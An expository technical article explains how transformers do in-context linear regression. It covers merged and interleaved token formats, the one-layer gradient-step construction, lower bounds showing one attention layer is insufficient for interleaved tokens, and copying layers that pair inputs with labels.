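# How transformers pair separate input and label tokens before they do regression in context

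## In-context regression and two ways to write the examples as tokens

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a large language model can be given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, and supply the missing translation. Most large language models are transformers, networks that map one sequence of vectors to another through a stack of layers. In-context learning is difficult to study in ordinary language because it is hard to say exactly what rule the examples define or how much of that rule the model already learned in training. Researchers therefore also study it on linear regression, where the rule is a short list of numbers and they can compute the best possible answer.

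In-context regression means predicting the label of a new input from example pairs in the context, with the model's weights fixed. Transformers can do it well, but how they do it depends on whether each input and its label enter the network as one vector or two. If they enter as two, the network has to combine each label with its input before it can do the regression. This pairing takes up part of the network and makes it harder to prove results about such models or reverse-engineer them.

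### The task

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set up the task in the form much later work follows. For each training sequence, they drew a new weight vector $w$ and inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from a standard normal distribution in $d = 20$ dimensions, and computed each label as $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, without noise. The model receives some pairs and then a query $x_q$, whose label $w \cdot x_q$ it must predict. Since $w$ changes with each sequence, the network cannot store it in its weights and must infer it, in some form, from the examples.

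Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, using a batch of 64 fresh sequences at each step. On new sequences, its error was close to that of least squares, the standard fitting method and the optimal one here. Least squares becomes exact with 20 examples, at which point the transformer's squared error, divided by $d$, was 0.02. With 40 examples it was 0.0006. The transformer could not have reached this accuracy by memorising weight vectors. Training had included 32 million of them, but they computed that even the best match among these would leave an expected error of about 0.2.

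In a small case, let $d = 2$ and $w = (2, -1)$. The first example is $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with label $y_1 = 2$, the second is $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with label $y_2 = -1$, and the query is $x_q = (1, 1)$. The true label of the query is $2 - 1 = 1$.

### Tokens and attention

A token is one element of the sequence that a transformer processes, and inside the network it is a vector, $e_j$. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query vector $q_j = W_Q e_j$, a key vector $k_j = W_K e_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V e_j$. (Every token has a query vector; the query token is the one that holds $x_q$.) To update token $j$, the layer takes the dot product of its query vector with the key of each token $i$, turns these scores into weights $a_{ij}$, and adds up the values with those weights. A fourth matrix, $P$, projects the sum back into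 the token's space:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i a_{ij}\, v_i .$$

The term $e_j$ on the right is the residual connection. With it, a layer adds to a token's existing content, which stays unless the layer subtracts it. A layer may run several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

In linear attention the weight is simply the score, $a_{ij} = k_i \cdot q_j$, so it may be negative and may have any size. Softmax attention, the standard kind, uses

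$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m \cdot q_j)},$$

which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. If one score is far above the others, nearly all the weight goes to that token. Much of the theory of in-context regression uses linear attention all the same. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the main reason, which is tractability: without the softmax, one can write the loss of the model out explicitly. There is an empirical reason too. Among the experiments of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, is one in which a single softmax head failed to match one step of gradient descent on the regression problem, while a single linear head matched it.

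Two other parts of the architecture, the causal mask and the position code, also matter for pairing. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Softmax attention enforces this by adding minus infinity to the scores of later tokens, which makes their weights zero. A position code is the part of a token's vector that encodes its place in the sequence. Some models add the code to the token's content, and others append it as extra coordinates. With neither a mask nor a position code, attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, because shuffling them leaves the sum over $i$ unchanged.

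### Merged and interleaved tokens

The merged format puts an input and its label in one token. As a matrix with one column per token, a sequence of $N$ examples and a query is

$$E_{\text{merged}} = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $N+1$ columns of $d+1$ numbers each. The zero in the last column is a blank where the prediction will appear. The interleaved format gives inputs and labels separate tokens, in alternation:

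$$E_{\text{interleaved}} = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & 0 & x_2 & 0 & \cdots & x_N & 0 & x_q \\ 0 & y_1 & 0 & y_2 & \cdots & 0 & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This has $2N+1$ columns. For the small example the two matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

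Both matrices contain the same data, but only the left one puts each label in the same column as its input. The 2 is directly below the input $(1, 0)$, so swapping the first two columns loses no information. In the right matrix, only the column order links the 2 to $(1, 0)$, and swapping the second and fourth columns gives a different function, with $w = (-1, 2)$. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that separate tokens therefore need position codes when every token may read every other.

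The formats go by several names. *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls merged data "structured" and interleaved data "unstructured". *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) calls the formats "Concat" and "Interleave", respectively.

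Garg and colleagues used the interleaved format, but encoded it slightly differently from the matrix above. They padded each scalar label with zeros to the length of an input, so that the label occupies the same coordinate as the first entry of an input, and then passed both inputs and labels through a learned linear map into a 256-dimensional space. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, incorrectly describe those tokens as linear transformations of the joined pair; the appendix of the original paper puts $x_i$ at position $2i-1$ and gives the labels their own positions. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, also kept inputs and labels in separate tokens, using vectors of $d+1$ numbers with one coordinate reserved for the label. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear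 Regression Transformers* (2025) also uses separate tokens, training two-layer transformers on $2K$ tokens for $K$ pairs.

Most theory built on linear attention uses merged tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues used them for most of their paper. Zhang and colleagues used them to prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings a single linear attention layer to a global minimum of the training loss from a suitable starting point. Dong and colleagues call the merged matrix the standard setup, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still uses it, with the label as the last element of each column. Anwar and colleagues use merged tokens for the one-layer linear model in their theorems and interleaved tokens for the GPT-2-style models in their experiments.

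Zhang and colleagues note that the matrix can be built in other ways and that the learning dynamics would then differ. Xing and colleagues object that merged tokens are unrealistic, since in text each word is its own token and nothing in the input marks which words form an example. They do not conclude that interleaving is better for the model. On their account, a transformer has to match each $x_i$ with its $y_i$, and merging the tokens removes that step.

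### A prediction at every input

Interleaving has a practical attraction that comes from how language models train. Such a model predicts the next token at every position at once, and the causal mask keeps the answer out of view. An interleaved regression sequence fits this scheme without alteration. At the token for $x_i$ the next token is $y_i$, and the tokens that the model may read are the $i-1$ earlier pairs and $x_i$ itself, which is exactly what a regression method would receive. Garg and colleagues minimised

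$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's output at the position of $x_i$, and they ignored its outputs at the label positions. At full length their 20-dimensional sequences held 41 pairs. One pass through the network therefore gave 41 predictions, the first from no examples and the last from 40.

Merged tokens do not allow this. The column for example $i$ already contains $y_i$, so predicting that label there is trivial, and predicting $y_{i+1}$ there is impossible because $x_{i+1}$ comes only in the next column. The only meaningful prediction is at the last column, where the label is left blank. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore computed their loss on the last token alone, and noted that this differs from the usual training. Training on contexts of every length in this format would require a separate sequence for each length.

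The additional predictions also give more information about what the model is doing. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* evaluates the loss at all the inputs because many regression algorithms make the same prediction when the context is large enough, but differ when there are few examples. The disadvantage of separate tokens is that pairing inputs with their labels takes an extra attention layer.

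### One gradient step in one attention layer

Merged tokens are popular in theoretical work in large part because of Proposition 1 in von Oswald and colleagues' paper. The proposition gives explicit weights with which one layer of linear attention performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context.

Gradient descent fits a weight vector by repeatedly moving it a small way in the direction that most reduces the error. Take the squared error of a linear model on the $N$ examples,

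$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

and start from $w = 0$. The gradient there is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ leads to $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i x_i$. For the query this new weight vector predicts

$$\hat{y}_q = w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

The right-hand side already has the shape of linear attention. It is a sum over examples in which each label $y_i$ has as its weight a dot product between two inputs. To obtain it, the scores must depend only on the inputs and the values only on the labels, and the following block matrices arrange that (the upper block acts on the $d$ coordinates of the input, the lower on the label):

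$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_d & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I_{d+1}.$$

With these weights token $i$ has the key $(x_i, 0)$ and the value $(0, -y_i)$, and token $j$ has the query vector $(x_j, 0)$. Their score is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The layer leaves the input part of every token alone and changes the label part to

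$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_j) = y_j - w_1 \cdot x_j .$$

The query token's label slot starts at zero and ends at $-\hat{y}_q$, so multiplying it by $-1$ at the end gives the prediction. The query token adds nothing to the sum because its value vector is zero. The paper's version also allows a nonzero initial weight matrix $W_0$, which appears in the lower left block of $W_V$. In that case, the keys and values must exclude the query token.

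In the small example, set $\eta/N = 1$. Both scores with the query are 1, because $(1,0)\cdot(1,1) = 1$ and $(0,1)\cdot(1,1) = 1$. The label slot of the query token changes from 0 to $-(2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 1) = -1$, and flipping the sign gives a prediction of 1, the true label. The labels in the example tokens also change, the first to $2 - (2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 0) = 0$ and the second to $-1 - (2 \cdot 0 + (-1) \cdot 1) = 0$. Each example's label slot now holds the error that the fitted model still makes on that example, which is 0 for both.

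Softmax weights would not give the same predictions. If the query token reads only the two examples, its equal scores become weights of one half each and the output is 0.5. Doubling $P$ would correct this. But for the query $(1, -1)$, whose true label is 3, the scores are 1 and $-1$. Linear attention gives $2 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-1) = 3$, while softmax attention turns the negative score into a small positive weight and, with the doubled $P$, gives about 3.28.

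One step gives the exact answer here because the inputs are perpendicular and of length one. In general, one step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i x_i (x_i \cdot w)$. Zhang and colleagues observe that with many examples and $\eta = 1$ this approaches $\Lambda w$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so the prediction is good only if $\Lambda$ is close to the identity. Even when it is, the covariance of a small sample can differ from the identity. For example, if the second example is instead $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with its correct label $y_2 = 1$, and $\eta/N$ is still 1, the prediction for $x_q = (1, 1)$ is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$, although the context contains the correct answer, 1. One step is a building block for in-context regression, but it doesn't explain well what a deep trained model achieves. Garg and colleagues included the one-step formula with $\eta = 1$ among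 their baselines, as an "averaging estimator", and their 12-layer transformer did far better.

The construction shows that such weights exist, and von Oswald and colleagues have good evidence that training finds them in the one-layer case. They trained a single linear attention layer on merged tokens, with ten examples in ten dimensions and a new task each time, and compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate. Both had the same loss, even on inputs scaled beyond the training range. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were close enough to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets worked as well as using either one.

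When such layers are stacked, the first leaves the remaining errors in the label slots, the second can take its own step on those errors, and the query token's slot accumulates the total with a minus sign. Trained stacks do somewhat better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the trained stacks' behaviour with a variant called GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs, replacing $x_j$ with $(I - \gamma X X^\top)x_j$, where $X$ is the matrix of example inputs and $\gamma$ is a tuned constant.

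All of this depends on the merged format. In each term $y_i (x_i \cdot x_q)$, the score comes from the key of token $i$ and the label from the value of the same token, so that token must hold both $x_i$ and $y_i$. Akyürek and colleagues started from interleaved tokens and needed several layers for a gradient step on a single example. One of the basic operations in their construction copies entries from one column into a later one.

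## Why one attention layer is not enough for separate tokens

A single layer of linear attention cannot take a gradient step on interleaved tokens, whatever its weights. This follows from a few lines of algebra and holds even when the tokens carry position codes. Softmax attention is harder to rule out, because its denominator mixes information from different tokens. The evidence against it consists of a theorem with strong assumptions, some small experiments, and lower bounds for related tasks.

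### The missing cross term

For the query token $e_q$, the linear attention update can be written as

$$e_q \leftarrow e_q + P\, W_V \Big( \sum_i e_i e_i^\top \Big) W_K^\top W_Q\, e_q .$$

The context enters only through the matrix $S = \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* uses a version of the same formula, $\frac{1}{N} X X^\top W X$, with a single trainable matrix $W$. Two contexts with the same $S$ and the same query therefore produce the same prediction. Summing over the example tokens gives, in the two formats,

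$$S_{\text{merged}} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum x_i x_i^\top & \sum y_i x_i \\ \sum y_i x_i^\top & \sum y_i^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{interleaved}} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum x_i x_i^\top & 0 \\ 0 & \sum y_i^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper right block of the merged matrix, $\sum y_i x_i$, is the weight vector after one gradient step, up to the factor $\eta/N$. In the interleaved matrix this block is zero, because every token has a zero either in its input part or in its label part. (The query token adds $x_q x_q^\top$ to the upper left block in both formats, which contains no label.)

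In the running example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels $2$ and $-1$, the matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the labels are instead $-2$ and $1$, the true weight vector becomes $(-2, 1)$, and the right answer for the query $(1,1)$ changes from $1$ to $-1$. The merged matrix changes, since its last column now begins with $-2$ and $1$. The interleaved matrix stays the same, because squaring the labels removes their signs. With interleaved tokens, the layer must therefore give the same prediction $\hat{y}$ for both contexts, and the total squared error, $(\hat{y}-1)^2 + (\hat{y}+1)^2 = 2\hat{y}^2 + 2$, is smallest at $\hat{y} = 0$.

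In general, if $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, as in Garg and colleagues' data, this layer can do no better than predict zero every time. More heads would not help, since every head uses the same $S$. An MLP, the small network that a standard transformer applies to each token separately after attention, would not help either, because its input is the same for $w$ and $-w$.

### Why position codes do not supply the product

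*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies one layer of softmax attention on merged pairs and omits position codes as unnecessary. Order matters for interleaved tokens, so position codes are the obvious remedy there.

Suppose that $x_i$ and $y_i$ both carry the code $p_i$ in extra coordinates, and that the codes of different pairs are perpendicular and of length one. The matrix $S$ then has two new blocks, $\sum x_i p_i^\top$ and $\sum p_i y_i$, which together contain all the data. Their product is the missing term:

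$$\Big(\sum_i x_i p_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_j p_j y_j\Big) = \sum_i x_i y_i .$$

The output of one linear attention layer is linear in $S$, so the layer can add the two blocks with any weights but cannot multiply them. A second layer could multiply them, since it works on the output of the first.

Put differently, each token contributes to the query token separately. The contribution of an input token depends on $x_i$, its position and the query, and that of a label token depends on $y_i$, its position and the query. If the model reads its prediction linearly from the layer's output, the prediction has the form

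$$\hat{y}_q = F(x_1, \ldots, x_N, x_q) + G(y_1, \ldots, y_N, x_q) .$$

Four versions of the running example show that no such sum can work. All four keep the query at $(1,1)$, but they negate the inputs, the labels, both or neither. Negating both leaves $w$ unchanged, while negating only one flips its sign, so the right answer is $1$ for the "both" and "neither" versions and $-1$ for the other two. For any $F$ and $G$, the predictions for "both" and "neither" must have the same total as the predictions for the other two, because each total contains the same four terms. But the right answers total $2$ for the first pair and $-2$ for the second. Predicting zero for all four is again the least bad choice.

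This extends to random data whenever the distributions of inputs and of weight vectors are symmetric around zero. The query's true label then has mean zero given all the inputs, and also given the query and all the labels, so it is uncorrelated with both $F$ and $G$. The argument holds for any position codes, any embedding of single tokens, any width and any number of heads. It also holds with a causal mask, which makes no difference at the last token of a single layer. It does not apply to a model with an MLP after the attention layer, because an MLP can multiply sums that reach it separately.

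### What the softmax denominator changes

A term such as $y_i (x_i \cdot x_q)$ contains three quantities, which interleaving puts in three separate tokens. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) describe the general difficulty in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*: standard attention captures interactions between pairs of tokens, while some tasks need interactions among three or more at once. They study attention mechanisms that score triples of tokens but require more computation.

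Softmax attention is not quite limited to pairs, however. Its weights share a denominator, to which every token contributes. If the values are the labels, one head gives the query token

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{s(y_i)}}{\sum_i e^{s(x_i)} + \sum_i e^{s(y_i)} + e^{s(x_q)}},$$

where $s(\cdot)$ is a token's score with the query. Changing $x_1$ changes the denominator and so the contribution of every label. The output is no longer a sum of separate parts, and the proof for linear attention fails.

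The coupling is weak, though, because within one head a change in the inputs multiplies all the labels' contributions by the same factor. The weight of $y_1$ relative to $y_2$ therefore depends on the two labels, their positions and the query, but never on $x_1$ or $x_2$. A regression step needs this relative weight to depend on the inputs, since $y_1$ should count for more when $x_1$ points the same way as the query.

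With position codes and enough heads, a softmax layer can get round this. Let one head attend only to the two tokens of example $i$, with score $0$ for the label token and $-z$ for the input token, where $z = \epsilon\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$ and $\epsilon$ is small. This head outputs $y_i/(1+e^{-z})$. A second head with the score $+z$ outputs $y_i/(1+e^{z})$, and the difference between the two is

$$y_i \tanh(z/2) \approx \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\, y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q) .$$

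With the right scaling, two such heads per example can approximate the gradient step to any accuracy. In the running example, four heads with $\epsilon = 0.1$ predict $0.999$ where the answer is $1$. One softmax layer on interleaved tokens can therefore approximate the step in principle, but this construction needs 60 heads for 30 examples, whereas one linear head on merged tokens handles any number of examples.

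### A theorem for one softmax layer

Xing and colleagues prove a negative result for softmax attention under narrower conditions. Their inputs are standard normal in $d$ dimensions, and their weight vectors are normal with covariance $I_d/d$, so a label has an average square of 1 and a model that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1. Theorem 1 concerns one layer of softmax attention applied directly to the interleaved matrix, without a learned embedding or a position code. It assumes that the product of the key and query matrices has the form

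$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ b^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $A$ and $b$ bounded, and that the number of examples $N$ goes to infinity. The conclusion is that, with or without a causal mask, the best $b$ shrinks to zero and the smallest achievable error stays of constant order. In other words, more examples do not drive the error to zero.

The zeros in the last column do not restrict the model when it predicts at an input token, because they multiply that token's empty label slot. The input tokens have scores $x_i^\top A x_q$, and the label tokens have scores $y_i (b \cdot x_q)$. Requiring $A$ and $b$ to be bounded does restrict the model, as does leaving out an embedding and position codes. The proof also takes the prediction from the label slot alone, so the input tokens affect the prediction only through the denominator.

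Like the argument for linear attention, the proof depends on the symmetry between $w$ and $-w$. With softmax, flipping the labels does change the output for a finite context, so the symmetry appears only after averaging. When $N$ is large, the sums in the numerator and the denominator are close to $N$ times their expected values. Given $w$, each label is normal with variance $\|w\|^2$, and the expected value of one term in the numerator is

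$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, e^{ty}\big] = \|w\|^2\, t\, e^{\|w\|^2 t^2/2}, \qquad t = b \cdot x_q .$$

This depends on the length of $w$ but not on its direction, and so does the denominator. So the model makes nearly the same prediction, $g$, for $w$ and for $-w$, while the true labels are $y_q$ and $-y_q$. The average loss over the two is $g^2 + y_q^2$, which is smallest when $g = 0$, and this requires $b$ to vanish.

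The theorem does not cover a fixed number of examples, weights that grow with $N$, a learned embedding, an MLP after the attention layer, or position codes. Xing and colleagues address position codes in Proposition 1, which states that one softmax layer with position codes still has an error of constant order once the label to be predicted and everything after it are removed from the context. Their proof uses "the same argument as in Theorem 1", which assumed that there were no position codes. That argument does not automatically carry over, because position codes can concentrate the attention on a few tokens, and a sum dominated by a few terms is not close to its expected value. The claim is plausible for a single head, but the proof as written does not establish it.

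### One-layer models in experiments

Xing and colleagues tested some of these cases. They adapted Garg and colleagues' code to inputs of 5 dimensions and contexts of 30 examples, and trained each model for 50,000 steps, which they considered enough for convergence. In the comparison without position codes, the models had one head and an embedding of 64 dimensions. The one-layer models failed with and without a causal mask, but a two-layer model with a mask succeeded. The one-layer models still failed with position codes, and the pattern was the same when the researchers ran each setting ten times.

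These models were less restricted than the one in the theorem. They had a finite context and a learned embedding, and the listed changes to the GPT-2 code do not include removing the MLP. Their failure is therefore evidence that the obstacle does not come only from the theorem's assumptions. However, this evidence covers only small models with few heads, and training can fail even when suitable weights exist.

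In one of the failures, the one-layer model had position codes but no mask, and its training loss fell almost to zero. The position codes let the token for $x_i$ attend to the next token, which contained the label. The model did badly at test time because the context ended at $x_i$, so there was no label to attend to. Evidently one attention layer can learn to bring $x_i$ and $y_i$ together, but in the interleaved format the regression step needs pairs that are already together when the layer begins.

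### Lower bounds from copying tasks

More general limits on one-layer transformers come from a task that resembles a lookup in the context. In the induction heads task, the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output whatever came after it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer softmax transformer can do this for sequences of length $n$ only if

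$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

that is, only if the product of the number of heads $h$, the embedding dimension $m$ and the bits of precision $p$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. The result allows any token embedding and any position code. Two layers need only a constant $h$ and $m$, and a precision that grows as $\log n$.

The proof uses a one-layer transformer to solve a communication problem. Alice has $k$ arbitrary bits, Bob has an index $i^*$, and Bob must learn bit $i^*$ from a single message. Alice must send at least $k$ bits because she does not know which one Bob needs. They build a sequence in which Bob's markers alternate with Alice's bits. The marker is a question mark before bit $i^*$ and a 0 before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction heads task outputs bit $i^*$ at the end. To let Bob compute this output, Alice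 only has to send, for each head, the weighted average of the values at her positions and the logarithm of their total weight, which Bob combines with his own. This takes about $mp$ bits per head, or $hmp$ bits for all $h$ heads, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$.

This sequence closely resembles an interleaved regression context, with markers as inputs, bits as labels and the last question mark as the query. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove a similar bound on communication for every way of dividing the tokens between Alice and Bob, including giving the inputs to one and the labels to the other. They also show that one layer can easily find a label when the query token states its position, because a transformer whose width grows only as $\log N$ can then output the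 symbol there.

Sanford and colleagues' bound does not carry over to linear regression in a useful form, because regression labels are not arbitrary. If Alice holds the labels and Bob holds the inputs and the query, she can send him $d$ labels whose inputs are linearly independent. Those $d$ labels are enough for Bob to solve for $w$, however long the context is. Dividing the data this way therefore cannot produce a bound that keeps growing with $N$ for noiseless regression.

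Sanford and colleagues' proof can give a bound that grows with $d$. In this version, the inputs of $d$ examples are the $d$ unit vectors along the axes, in an order Bob chooses, and the query is always the unit vector along the first axis. The right answer is the label of the example whose input matches the query, and the labels can be any bits, so the proof applies with $d$ in place of $n$. But a token that stores a general $d$-dimensional input usually has at least $d$ coordinates already, so this bound excludes almost nothing. It also concerns the worst case, while regression experiments measure average error on random inputs.

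*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) shows that even with unlimited precision, one softmax layer needs an embedding or an output MLP that grows as a power of $n$ to detect whether two numbers in a list sum to zero. The proof has to limit the size of the MLP, because a softmax layer with infinite precision can pack the whole input into the digits of a number, and a large enough MLP can then compute anything from it. In the same setting, a layer of constant size can recognise a palindrome, which also requires comparing tokens in pairs, so the need to relate two tokens in the context does not by itself make a task hard for one layer.

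Nearest-neighbour prediction is closer to regression than any of these tasks. The model receives $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, then a query, and must return the label of the most similar input. Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer of logarithmic size that does this, but their lower bound for the task applies to recurrent networks, not one-layer transformers.

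## How an attention layer copies one token into its neighbour

A transformer that receives inputs and labels as separate tokens can use one attention layer, called a copying layer, to put each input and its label into the same token, and a later layer to do the regression. The copying layer works because a head that puts all its attention weight on one token outputs that token's value vector unchanged. For the copy to work in every context, the weights must depend on the tokens' positions, not their contents.

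### Position codes, values and the residual connection

Let token $j$ consist of some content $c_j$, which is an input or a label, and a position code $p_j$ in separate coordinates. The simplest code is one-hot: $p_j$ has as many entries as there are tokens, with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Let $S$ be the matrix with ones just below the diagonal, which shifts each code to the next one, so that $S p_j = p_{j+1}$. If the key of token $i$ is its own code, $p_i$, and the query vector of token $j$ is the shifted code, $S p_j$, their score is

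$$k_i \cdot q_j = p_i \cdot p_{j+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j+1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights, so token $j$ attends only to token $j+1$. With $S^\top$ in place of $S$, it would attend only to token $j-1$.

The value matrix selects which part of the neighbour's content to copy, and $P$ determines which coordinates receive it. The residual connection then adds the copy to what the token already contains. If the receiving coordinates are empty, the token then holds both pieces of content in separate coordinates. Otherwise, the copy mixes with the old content, and the layer has to subtract the old content at the same time.

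In the interleaved sequence, each input token has an empty label coordinate, and each label token has empty input coordinates. An attention layer can therefore copy each label back into its input token or each input forward into its label token.

### Copying the label back

Von Oswald and colleagues copy the label back in their Proposition 3, which turns interleaved tokens into the merged tokens that their gradient step needs. They pad the contents with zeros to the length of the position codes, so that each token has two halves of equal size, $e_j = (c_j, p_j)$. The label occupies the last coordinate of its content, which is also where the last entry of an input goes. There is no blank half, so the layer overwrites the position code. The matrices are

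$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & S \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & -S^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = I .$$

Token $i$ then has the value $(0,\; c_i - p_{i-1})$. Since token $j$ reads token $j+1$, its update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} c_j \\ p_j \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ c_{j+1} - p_j \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} c_j \\ c_{j+1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

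The code $p_j$ cancels and the next token's content takes its place. For an input token this gives $x_i$ in the upper half and $y_i$ in the last coordinate of the lower half. (The published appendix has $S$ where $W_V$ needs $S^\top$, which would subtract the wrong code, and it numbers the copied label as if it belonged to the next example. The formulas above correct both slips.)

The last token needs separate treatment because no token follows it. Its shifted code is zero, so linear attention copies nothing into it, and it keeps its own position code. That code has its 1 in the last coordinate, where the query token's label slot should be blank, so another head has to remove the 1.

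The label tokens also cause a problem, because each has copied the next input and now contains $y_i$ in the upper half and $x_{i+1}$ in the lower half. The regression step would use it as one more example, with $y_i$ as the input and the last entry of $x_{i+1}$ as the label. In the running example, the inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the labels are $2$ and $-1$, and the right answer for the query $(1,1)$ is 1. The first label token becomes a false example with input $(0,2)$ and label 1, and the second becomes one with input $(0,-1)$ and label 1. Together they add $2 - 1 = 1$ to the prediction, raising it from 1 to 2 even if the query token's slot is clean.

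Von Oswald and colleagues point out that such overlapping pairs are desirable in language, where any two successive tokens might be an input and an output. For regression, they propose a two-head layer that makes the copy at input tokens and sets each label token to zero by subtracting it from itself.

This clean-up is unnecessary if the label has a coordinate of its own and the layer copies only that coordinate. The position codes can then stay where they are. The last token can read the first one, which is an input token and has no label to pass on. Without the position codes, the running example becomes

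$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first and third columns are now the merged pairs. The second and fourth still hold their labels, but their input part is zero, so their score with every token in the regression step is zero. They don't contribute to the prediction, and they don't change, however many steps follow.

### Copying the input forward

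An attention layer can copy a label back into the token for $x_i$ only if that token can attend to the next one, which a causal mask prevents. Without the mask, a model trained to predict the label at every input could simply copy the answer. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by computing the loss only at the query token.

With a causal mask, the attention layer has to copy the input forward into the label token. This works for training at every position, because the token for $x_i$ never receives $y_i$ and the label tokens before it hold the complete earlier pairs.

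Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, give a construction of this kind, in which a single head copies every input into the next token. They replace softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and then divide by the number of tokens in view. The weight that token $k$ gives to token $\ell$ is therefore $\frac{1}{k}\max(0, k_\ell \cdot q_k)$. Their position code contains the numbers $1, k, k^2$ and $k^3$, from which the matrices form

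$$q_k = (k^3,\; k^2,\; k), \qquad k_\ell = (-1,\; 2\ell + 2,\; -\ell^2 - 2\ell).$$

Multiplying these out gives the score

$$k_\ell \cdot q_k = k\,\big(1 - (k - \ell - 1)^2\big).$$

For the preceding token, $\ell = k-1$, the square is zero and the score is $k$. For the token itself and the token two places back, the square is 1 and the score is zero. All earlier tokens have negative scores, which the ReLU sets to zero. Dividing by $k$ then gives the preceding token a weight of exactly 1 and every other token a weight of 0.

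In the running example, the fourth token contains the label $-1$. This token's query vector is $(64, 16, 4)$, and its scores with the four tokens it can attend to are $-12$, $0$, $4$ and $0$. The weights are therefore $0$, $0$, $1$ and $0$, so the head attends only to the third token, which contains the input $(0,1)$.

The value of each token is simply its input part. At a label token this part is zero, so an input token, which reads the label token before it, receives nothing. The first token has no predecessor and also receives nothing. The result is

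$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & 0 & x_2 & 0 & x_q \\ 0 & y_1 & 0 & y_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_1 & x_2 & x_2 & x_q \\ 0 & y_1 & 0 & y_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

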